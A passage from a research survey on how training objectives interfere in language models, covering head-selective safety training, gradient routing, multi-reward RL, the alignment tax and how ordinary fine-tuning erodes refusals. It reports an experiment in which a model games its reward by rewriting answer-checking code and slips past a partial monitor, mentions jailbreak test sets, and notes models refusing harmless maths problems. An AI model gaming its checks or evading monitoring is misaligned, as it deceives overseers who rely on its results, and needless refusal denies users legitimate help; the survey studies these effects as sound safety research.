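The Cityscapes comparison used equal loss weights, which were seldom among the best in Xin and colleagues' search, so some of Recon's gain there may come from correcting a difference in scale between the tasks' losses. Shi and colleagues' theorem proves that one small step lowers the total training loss more after the split. This doesn't show that the gain comes from reducing conflict, because the theorem's condition holds for any two non-identical gradients of equal length, even ones that mostly agree.

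Recon selected mostly the same layers on different datasets when the network architecture was the same. Developers therefore need to search only once per architecture, but the overlap also suggests that the scores reflect the architecture as much as the relationship between the tasks.

### Skipping attention heads during safety training

A language model's parameters can be divided more finely than by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and an 8-billion-parameter model has about a thousand of them. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) proposed CAST, which scores each head before safety training and then updates only those where training should do little damage to other abilities.

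The score combines two measurements. For each head, CAST computes the cosine between the gradient on 500 harmful prompts and the gradient on 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. It then switches the head off and records how much the model's general accuracy and refusal rate change. It converts those changes to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, r_gen and r_safe, and computes

C = (1 − cosine)/2 × exp(r_gen − r_safe)

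For example, a head with a cosine of −0.2 that ranks at 0.9 for general accuracy and 0.3 for refusals scores 0.6 × e^0.6, or about 1.09. Swapping the ranks lowers the score to about 0.33. High scores mark heads that matter more to general ability than to refusals and whose gradients conflict.

Cai and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune one matrix in each chosen head of three chat models. The training data was 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests. The table gives the average score on four knowledge and maths tests, then the average percentage of harmful requests that the model resisted on three test sets.

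| Heads updated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Updating every head cut Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.4% to 20.8%, partly because the model stopped showing its reasoning and partly because it refused harmless problems, including one about a babysitter's pay. Updating only the lowest-scoring quarter of heads kept accuracy at 77.2%, but on Qwen and Mistral it left safety 7 to 8 points lower than updating every head did.

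Most of the recovered ability came from updating fewer heads, regardless of which ones. Training a random quarter of the heads achieved 74% to 88% of CAST's improvement in general ability over full training. Choosing heads by score added a few points. On Qwen, the score distinguished only the lowest-scoring quarter from the others, since training any of the other three left general ability between 53% and 55%. Cai and colleagues report strong correlations between a quarter's score and the general ability lost by training it, but each correlation is calculated from four data points.

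The map also depends on the questions used to compute the scores. When Cai and colleagues used 100 GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions, updating Llama's lowest-scoring quarter of heads gave 63.4% on GSM8K, while updating the next quarter up gave 83.4%. They suggest that switching off one head at a time understates its role in reasoning, because other heads can compensate. The map also omits feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, and it stays fixed even if the location of the conflict changes during training.

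PCGrad did better here than in the joint-training comparisons. Applied to all of Llama's heads, it kept general ability at 59.7%. Combining it with CAST raised that to 64.8%, and safety was near 90% in both cases. These runs computed a capability gradient from stored MMLU questions, which plain safety training never uses, so PCGrad worked more like GEM with a small memory than like a method that reweights losses already in the mixture.

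### Gradient routing

CAST decides which weights one training run may change. Gradient routing makes that decision separately for each example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward calculation alone, so all parts of the network can contribute to every answer, and mask the gradients on the way back. In its simplest form, the update to region r of the network on example x is

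θᵣ ← θᵣ − η mᵣ(x) ∇ᵣL(x)

where mᵣ(x) is 1 if the example may train that region and 0 if it may not. The main use so far has been removal. A developer adds spare neurons, sends the updates from unwanted data to them, and deletes them after training.

Deleting the unwanted data would be simpler than routing if the developer could find all of it. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing also works on unlabeled data, through an effect they call absorption. Labeled examples build features in the chosen region of the network, and those features also help predict similar unlabeled examples. This reduces the error on the unlabeled examples, so they cause only small updates to the rest of the network. In one test, the researchers routed the updates for the single word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that dimension included Oregon,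 Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed the updates for those words.

When only some of the unwanted text was labeled, routing removed more of the targeted ability than data filtering did. DEMix failed this test unless all of that text was labeled, because its main expert learned from the unlabeled examples. But routing damaged performance on other text in proportion to the amount of data routed. In a 700-million-parameter model, deleting the region that held virology knowledge raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on virology text, and the model needed a short training run to repair the damage.

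In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by switching off the reserved region while training on some text known to be ordinary, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. An attacker needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to restore the ability, as many as for a model whose training data had excluded biology and neighboring subjects. When unlearning was instead applied to a finished model, restoring the ability took only 50 steps. Using the method was equivalent to wasting about 5% to 6% of the training computation. In a smaller test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens taught the remaining network only as much as about 1 million would normally teach. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8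 million to 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues extended routing to four removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They measured ability as the share of a standard model's training computation needed to reach the same loss. With half the labels missing, ability on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters. Unlike the adapters, the modules worked together without losing performance.

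These tests all removed knowledge, but Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to a behavior, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL on arithmetic puzzles, where it could cheat by rewriting the code that checked its answer. A monitor caught one way of cheating and missed the others. When they penalized the cheating it caught, the model learned a different trick and used it on about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues instead added two adapters and let flagged attempts update only one of them. With both adapters active, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. After they deleted the adapter that held the cheating, the rate was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 points more puzzles than before training.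 Without routing, the same two adapters left a cheating rate of about 22%.

The undetected tricks never appeared in this experiment, probably because the model already earned full reward through the detected one. Ward and colleagues found little direct support for absorption, because gradient sizes didn't differ between the adapters as clearly as they had in Shilov and colleagues' models. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. When a prompt told it to cheat, the routed model never did, while the untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without such a prompt the benefit was unclear, and each method had only one run on 99 tasks. Routing can also fail if useful skills end up in the adapter that the developer deletes, or if the model learns to cheat on every attempt and so produces no honest work to reinforce.

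### Protection, spread and removal in alignment

Separation could protect refusals from later training, but these experiments don't test that directly. PackNet and progressive networks fully protected earlier tasks in experiments on image labeling and games, where the task is known. CAST protects maths and general knowledge from safety training, not refusals from maths training. Even if a chat model's refusals were stored in fixed weights, maths training would in most designs still change the layers that provide input to those weights.

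Separating parameters should also limit the intended spread of an alignment objective. In the closest test, which concerns knowledge, Roland and colleagues vary how often data meant for a module also updates the shared core. Updating the core more often makes the model more competent in the module's subject but makes the module harder to remove cleanly. The evidence on safety is mixed. When only the lowest-scoring quarter of heads was updated, Llama resisted slightly more attacks on two test sets from outside the training source than when every head was updated. But Qwen resisted only 76.9% of the prompts in DAN, a set written to get models to bypass their safeguards, compared with 91.1% after full training.

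A behavior can probably spread to any input on which its module is active. Ward and colleagues found that their cheating adapter sometimes caused other kinds of cheating in other environments. An adapter trained to refuse political manipulation could similarly change replies on any subject if it ran on every request. If it ran only on political requests, it would avoid the over-refusal that López-Ávila and colleagues saw, but lose the large drop in unsafe answers on other subjects. These predictions are inferences, since none of these papers trained such a module.

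The risk of losing a behavior along with its module has firmer support, because gradient routing is designed to allow deletion. Ordinary models may already be vulnerable. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which switching off 0.2% to 3% of a model's neurons almost eliminated its safety behavior. Its training method makes that behavior more redundant, so that removing the neurons does more damage to the model's ordinary accuracy. None of these studies built a refusal module and tried to delete it, but anyone with an open model's weights could leave out an adapter.

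A developer could instead keep refusals in the shared core and put dangerous knowledge in the removable modules. Roland and colleagues built the modules for that purpose, but they didn't test whether the separation survives instruction tuning or safety training.

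## How do alignment objectives interfere with each other and with capabilities?

Developers usually train several alignment objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, into the same weights that hold the model's skills. These objectives can interfere with one another during joint training, and later safety training can weaken skills the model already had.

### Several rewards for the same response

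In RL, a developer who wants correct, clear and short responses can score each response for all three qualities and train on the combined score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining such objectives. Five work on the rewards, and the simplest of these adds them with equal weights. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) weight the objectives' gradients.

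The main tests used maths problems and three rewards, each either 0 or 1. A response earned the accuracy reward for a correct final answer, the clarity reward for showing its steps and marking its answer, and the concision reward for being shorter than the average training response so far.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, accuracy with equally weighted rewards rose from 2% to about 50% and then fell to 36%. Meanwhile, responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113, and nearly all came to earn the clarity reward. Seven of the other eight methods also lost accuracy after an early peak, and the eighth never learned the task. RL can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained the model on accuracy alone. Accuracy then fell 6 points from its peak instead of 14, ending at 54%, so the other rewards caused most of the drop.

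The same procedure worked much better on Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the next generation. Seven of the nine methods improved all three rewards, and only equal weighting lost accuracy. The two generations also differed at larger sizes. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B, whose responses stayed several times longer.

Rewarding brevity did similar damage in other tasks. When training rewarded both working code and brevity, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. Summaries of news articles shrank to about 4 tokens and lost most of their content.

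These rewards mostly concern style and skill. Lu and Jiang included one safety dataset, but they measured harmlessness with a toxicity classifier that scored the model 99.9% before training, so interference had almost no room to appear.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, report a clearer conflict between two alignment objectives. One method they compare is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two example responses. Llama3-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 7.5% on HarmBench before this training. DPO on preferences for helpful answers raised the rate to 57.3%, while DPO on preferences for safe answers lowered it to 5.7%. A mixture of the two raised it to 15.6%, about twice the original rate.

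### The covariance rule

Lu and Jiang derive a condition for when training on a combined score improves each reward. Suppose the model gives response y the probability p(y), and the combined score of that response is s(y). An idealized RL step multiplies each probability by exp(ηs(y)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a small step size η, the new probability is approximately

p(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

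where s̄ is the average score. Responses that score above average become more likely, and the others become less likely. The average value of one reward r therefore changes by

η Σ p(y) r(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η Cov(r, s)

To first order, a reward rises if its covariance with the combined score is positive, meaning that responses with a high combined score also tend to earn more of that reward. It falls if the covariance is negative.

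When the score is a weighted sum of rewards with weights λⱼ, the covariance for reward m splits into

Cov(rₘ, s) = λₘ Var(rₘ) + Σ λⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ), summed over the other rewards j

The first term, the reward's own weighted variance, is never negative, so the reward falls only if its negative covariance with the others outweighs that term. This has the same form as the earlier condition for a joint step to harm a task, ‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_B < 0. A developer can increase the first term by raising the reward's weight.

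Lu and Jiang illustrate the rule with a model that has only two responses to a prompt. Suppose one is a correct but long answer and the other is short but wrong. With weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on concision, the correct answer scores 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7. If p is the probability of the wrong answer, the covariance between accuracy and the score is

p(1 − p) × (accuracy gap) × (score gap)

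where both gaps are the correct answer's value minus the wrong answer's. At p = 0.5, with an accuracy gap of 1 and a score gap of −0.4, the covariance is 0.25 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The rule predicts that a step with η = 0.1 lowers average accuracy by about 0.01.

The rule's prediction is close here even for a large step. With η = 1, the exact update raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.599, so accuracy falls by 0.099, compared with a predicted 0.1. After ten such steps, the model gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, and the covariance has shrunk to about −0.007. A covariance near zero can therefore mean either that an objective is safe or that training has already destroyed the model's accuracy.

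The idealized step changes each response's probability directly, whereas real training changes shared weights. Lu and Jiang extend the rule to GRPO, a common RL method that compares a group of responses to the same prompt and clips its updates to limit how far one step can move the model. The extension holds if clipping removes only a small part of the update. The experimental pattern also stayed about the same under GRPO. Interference appeared under nearly every method on the two small Qwen2.5 models but under only one of ten on Qwen3-1.7B.

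### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, adjusts the weight on each reward during training. It keeps a running average of the covariance between each reward and the weight that the RL update gives each response. If that average falls below a target, COVER multiplies the reward's own weight by exp(rate × shortfall). Otherwise it leaves the weight alone, so it behaves like a fixed weighted sum when every average is at or above its target. It doesn't need to compute a separate gradient for each objective.

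The table gives averages over three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B in which the controller started with equal weights. The accuracy weight is accuracy's share of the total weight at the end of training.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 35.2% | 15.8 points | 0.97 |
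| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 0.86 |

The covariance for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, so low targets changed little. Targets of 0.20 and above could not be reached, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. At those settings it worked more like a schedule that steadily shifts weight to accuracy than like a controller, and it reduced concision somewhat. The timing of the weight changes may still matter. On an instruction-following test, COVER satisfied 71% of the constraints, compared with 68% when the weights were fixed at COVER's own averages, a gap about twice the standard deviation between runs.

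COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. For code, it reduced the drop in pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points. It didn't prevent the decline in summaries, whose coverage of the original article nearly halved in the first ten steps, before the weight had changed much. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped, and a target of 0.40 made accuracy fall further at first than equal weights did.

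### Interference without strong gradient conflict

Lu and Jiang also measured the cosines between the three rewards' gradients. These were mostly non-negative and moved toward zero during training, so by the usual test the objectives didn't conflict. The covariance rule also failed on the maths problems, where accuracy had a negative covariance with the score on fewer than 1% of training prompts but fell by about 14 points from its peak. The rule did better on instruction following, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and declined slightly. But Lu and Jiang's helpfulness reward was only a word count, so the conflict was between two length targets.

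Both measures describe one small step, while the loss of accuracy built up over hundreds. Both can also miss changes that spread between prompts. On an easy problem, a shorter answer may be just as correct, so rewarding brevity does no harm. On a hard problem, every sampled answer may be wrong, so accuracy has zero covariance with any other reward. Neither prompt shows a conflict, but because prompts share weights, the model learns to write shorter answers everywhere, including on problems of middling difficulty that it needs longer answers to solve. The concision reward pushes responses to be shorter still, because its threshold falls as they shrink. This explanation fits the shrinking responses, but Lu and Jiang didn't test it.

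Another theory may explain why Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 behave differently. In this theory, training on the combined score can stall at a poor solution that favors the easy rewards if the model gives the best response little probability, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. A model that already solves problems well would then be easier to train on several rewards. The theory has not been tested directly because some of its quantities require too much computation for modern language models.

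### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability a model loses through safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

Researchers disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as unavoidable, stating that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, describes several related trade-offs that appear under particular training and testing conditions, and argues against assuming the loss is unavoidable.

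Sun and colleagues' own measurements fit the second view better, since the tax varied widely between tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Its MMLU score fell only from 73.5% to 72.1%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 64.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 0.5%.

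### Projecting safety updates away from general ability

Sun and colleagues treat the tax as a form of forgetting. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), removes the parts of each safety update that would change performance on a few reference tasks:

1. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch from each reference set. The main experiments used two sets, one of helpful answers and one about truthfulness, with 100 to 200 examples each.
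2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, dropping any that nearly repeat another. Together they span the reference subspace, and the columns of a matrix U hold them.
3. Replace the safety gradient g with g − U(Uᵀg), the part of g at right angles to the subspace, and take the training step along it.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and one reference gradient, (1, 2). A safety gradient of (2, −2) conflicts with the reference gradient, so OGPSA changes it to (2.4, −1.2), as PCGrad did. OGPSA also changes a safety gradient of (2, 1) to (1.2, −0.6), even though the original gradient would have lowered the reference loss. Gradient episodic memory would keep (2, 1) unchanged, because it modifies only gradients that would raise the reference loss. OGPSA gives up some positive transfer to keep the reference losses steady.

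The table gives results after SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety on harmful requests, and higher scores are safer. For the "general data" rows, training replayed 10,000 ordinary examples alongside the safety data.

| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
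| Safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| With general data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 4.1 | 66.7 |
| With OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |

On Qwen, OGPSA restored instruction following almost completely with little change in safety. On Llama, it recovered more than half of the loss on IFEval but lost part of the safety gain. Replaying general data also protected capability, but it weakened the safety training much more. OGPSA took less time than replay, with an SFT run lasting 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

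Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the average gain over ten tests from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These figures average the percentage change on each test, so a test with a very low starting score has a large influence. SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement on Qwen and more than all of it on Llama, although its scores are all below 4%. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual tests. The recovery on IFEval is better evidence than the average.

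The choice of reference data matters. In the DPO-only runs, a reference direction from helpful answers alone left SimpleQA at 1.9%, while one from truthfulness data restored it to 3.2%. A subspace computed once and never refreshed gave 1.5%, no better than plain DPO, presumably because the gradients no longer applied once the model had moved. OGPSA also raised the StrongReject score after DPO from 63.6 to 72.6, which doesn't fit the first-order argument because the projection can only remove part of the safety gradient.

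Sun and colleagues say that gradient interference is only one cause of the alignment tax, along with the choice of data, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the tests. A model that refuses a harmless maths problem, as some Llama models did in Cai and colleagues' experiments, scores zero on it even if its maths ability is intact. Projecting gradients can't fix an objective that rewards excessive refusal.

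Other recent methods apply similar projections during RL. Niu and colleagues build theirs from a layer's inputs instead of its gradients. They record the activations that general tasks produce, and remove any part of a safety update that would change the layer's output on them. This relies on the factoring described earlier, in which two texts interfere in a layer only if their activations overlap. An exact projection would leave these outputs unchanged, whatever the safety objective. But activations fill nearly every direction to some extent, so the method ignores the weakest directions to leave room for the safety update.

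*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on safety and reasoning together and projects the safety gradient only when it opposes the reasoning gradient. The tests covered models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Removing the projection from the 7-billion-parameter version lowered its score on 500 maths problems from 93.1% to 90.6%, a difference of about 12 problems. Even with the full method, the model's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% before safety training to 33.7% after it.

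### SFT and RL across separate tasks

Two studies from 2026 found that RL was especially resistant to interference when the objectives were separate tasks with separate prompts, although the results described above might suggest the opposite.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths, science, logic and coding, one after another. SFT left the model's scores 23.1% lower on average than before training, while RL raised them by 24.9%. Most of SFT's average loss came from logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. SFT improved every task when the four datasets were mixed in one run, so the losses came from forgetting between stages rather than an inability to learn the tasks together.

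The weight changes differed in three ways:

- **Size.** The average length of the change was about 7.4 for SFT and 0.03 for RL.
- **Sparsity.** About 93% of the parameters moved by more than 0.00001 under SFT, compared with about 20% under RL.
- **Direction.** The cosine between two tasks' changes was about 0.1 or more in size for SFT and about 0.00001 for RL, so RL's changes were almost exactly at right angles.

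The study also derives upper limits on the expected dot product between two tasks' gradients. Under SFT, the limit is the product of the two tasks' typical gradient lengths. Under RL with GRPO, it is the product of the two tasks' gradient variation across responses to the same prompt. Those responses all come from the current model, so they tend to be alike. The measured variation was about 0.01, compared with gradient lengths of about 7 for SFT.

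Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, tested interference by merging models. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, then combined the weight changes of two copies at a time without further training. With a merging method that trims small changes and resolves opposite signs, SFT models lost 19% of their performance on average and RL models lost 7.1%. But the RL models' accuracy on logic puzzles fell by 24% with this method and by 56% with simple averaging of the weights.

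Ren and colleagues then moved single-task SFT and RL models a fixed distance through weight space. Moving in a random direction barely affected either kind of model, but moving the same distance toward the merged weights hurt only the SFT models. The damage therefore depended on the direction of the other task's update as well as its size.

They attribute RL's advantage partly to its training data. Maths training changed the weights by a vector of length 6.50 under ordinary SFT, 2.36 under SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself, and 0.78 under RL. Learning answers in the model's own style requires smaller weight changes than learning answers written by a human or another model. *SafeSteer* (2026) applies the same idea to safety, training a student model on its own responses under the guidance of a safer teacher. On 300 ordinary prompts, the student's internal activations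 stayed almost identical to the original model's, while the teacher's shifted a lot.

RL updates also shrink as the model nears a perfect success rate. GRPO weights each response by how far its reward lies above or below the group average. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the average size of this difference is 2p(1 − p), which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.18 at p = 0.9. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which slows the decline, but the update still vanishes when every response is correct. SFT gradients shrink too once the model predicts the target confidently, so Ren and colleagues go too far in saying that SFT keeps updating at a fixed strength. But SFT does keep pushing the model toward one exact wording even after it can give the right answer in its own words.

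Finally, RL learns from bad responses as well as good ones. When Ren and colleagues removed the updates from below-average responses, single-task accuracy fell and the models lost more performance after merging.

### Unequal gradients in multi-task RL

Tasks with perpendicular gradients can still compete for a share of each training step. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on a mix of equally sampled tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient length for coding was up to 15 times that for competition maths. Among three maths tasks, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, so its gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long.

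Developers often cap the length of the combined gradient to keep training stable. If an arithmetic gradient and a harder maths gradient are perpendicular, and the first is 5.7 times as long, the harder task's component is only about 17% as long as the capped step. The model therefore learns the harder task slowly, even though the two gradients don't conflict.

Wu and colleagues found that long gradients didn't mark the tasks with the most to gain. Coding had one of the smallest improvements in reward despite its long gradients, and arithmetic stopped improving early while its gradients stayed the longest. When they sampled tasks with longer gradients more often, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the mixed tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the maths tasks. The imbalance in gradient length didn't match differences in reward, text length or the size of GRPO's response weights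 across tasks, so its cause remains unknown. The imbalance may explain why, in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, RL on mixed data gained only 12.6%, about half as much as training on one task after another.

### Why separate tasks coexist while rewards on one response compete

Lu and Jiang found interference under GRPO, the same algorithm that kept separate tasks apart in the other two studies. The difference lies in which responses the rewards score. Suppose GRPO samples G responses to a prompt, and each has a gradient that would make it more likely. For simplicity, let every response gradient have squared length v² and the same dot product c with every other. GRPO's weights for each reward sum to zero across the group, so the shared part c cancels partly, and the dot product between two rewards' gradients is

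(v² − c) / G × (covariance of the two rewards)

leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The rewards act on the same responses, so their covariance decides whether they cooperate. If two responses are correct but long and two are short but wrong, the covariance between accuracy and concision is −0.25 and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With equal weights they cancel and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With more weight on concision, it learns to give the wrong answer.

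Suppose one reward scores responses to a maths problem and the other scores responses to a request for help with fraud. If every maths response's gradient has about the same dot product with every fraud response's gradient, that shared value cancels because the weights sum to zero. The two rewards' gradients are then nearly perpendicular, however the rewards are distributed.

The cancellation should fail when responses to the two prompts resemble each other in certain ways. For example, a refusal to help kill a neighbour resembles a refusal to help kill a computer process more than it resembles instructions for killing the process. Rewarding the first refusal would make the second more likely even under RL, so over-refusal could persist after a switch from SFT. The two studies covered skills such as maths, coding and logic puzzles, and neither trained refusals. A reward that applies to every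 prompt, such as one for concision, can also introduce competing objectives for a single response in tasks that otherwise would not interfere with each other.

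## Why does harmless fine-tuning weaken safety training?

A company that fine-tunes a finished chat model on its own data usually trains only on the new task, without safety examples, and this can weaken the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca weakened a model's safety training. They also found that 100 harmful examples were enough to compromise it, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

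The Alpaca result is harder to explain, because harmless data doesn't reward compliance with harmful requests. Researchers have since proposed three causes. A few unusual examples may have gradients that conflict with refusals. The curvature of the loss may steer training toward the weights that refusals depend on. Fine-tuning may also damage the last layers, which turn the recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

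### How much 100 harmless examples can do

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two versions of each with extra safety training, one on 256 refusals and one on about 10,000. The original models complied with 6% to 7% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a public test set, and the versions with extra training complied with none. After supervised fine-tuning of all the weights on 100 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca, all six models complied with between 60% and 86%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, resulted in rates of 65% to 80%. A Llama model that had learned its refusals through direct preference optimization (DPO) went from 0% to 67%.

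General ability also declined. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Any routine check would have led a developer to discard that model. Qwen lost less, about 5 points after 100 examples.

LoRA, a gentler form of training, did far less harm. The same 100 examples left Llama's attack success rate at 2.4%, slightly below where it started, and its MMLU score at 68.2%. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Safety Offset Learning*. LoRA training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples left a model's average harmfulness unchanged on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. Safety fell when training taught the model to answer harmless requests that it had been refusing, so developers who fine-tune a model to reduce over-refusal have reason to keep testing whether it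 still refuses harmful requests.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* used a similar five-point scale and two smaller models. The table shows the results for 100 Alpaca examples.

| Study and model | Measure | Before | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success rate | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success rate | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
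| *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Llama-3.2-3B | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Qwen3-1.7B | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | 1.24 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | 1.01 | not tested | 1.00 |

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of data. Training on 100 GSM8K maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score to 3.42 but Llama-3.2-3B's only to 1.38. Heimann and Jacob had also found that Llama-3.2-3B kept almost all its refusals after maths training.

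### Conflict from a few unusual examples

He and colleagues (2024) ranked Alpaca's examples by how closely their activations or gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100, most of which were in list format, significantly weakened its refusals. Guan and colleagues (2025) also traced severe damage to a small number of outliers in harmless data. If a few examples cause the damage, a company could remove them and train on the rest.

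*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers some evidence that the ranking carries over to models it was not built for. In its experiments, newer models were trained on the 100 top-ranked examples that He and colleagues had chosen with Llama-2. When all weights were trained, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.70 for harmfulness, compared with 1.76 after training on 100 random examples, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.68, compared with 2.92. With LoRA, the selected examples made Llama no more harmful than random ones did.

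Guo and colleagues ran the opposite test, training Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that each group's method ranked lowest, which should be the safest. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Random 100 | Lowest 100, He and colleagues' ranking | Lowest 100, Guan and colleagues' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
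| With about 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Every low-ranked set still pushed the rate above 50%, so a model can lose its refusals without the examples that these rankings flag. He and colleagues' method did lower the rate by 20 points on average, and Guan and colleagues' method lowered it by about 8, although in one case the low-ranked set from Guan and colleagues' method did more damage than the random one. Guo and colleagues used only two random seeds, so a difference of a few points in any one cell means little. They write that the highest-ranked examples did comparable damage, but they give figures only for the lowest-ranked and random sets.

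A low-ranked example can still conflict with safety training, because He et al.'s ranking compares each example with harmful data instead of with refusals, and it describes the model only before fine-tuning starts.

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict with refusals by computing the cosine between the gradient on a user's data and the gradient on a small set of safety examples. It was 0.02 when the user's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. An average near zero can include individual examples that conflict and others that help, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless data as a whole pushes against refusals. Conflict explains why malicious data is so damaging and why some harmless examples are worse than others, but it doesn't explain most of the damage from random harmless examples.

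### A path that bends toward refusals

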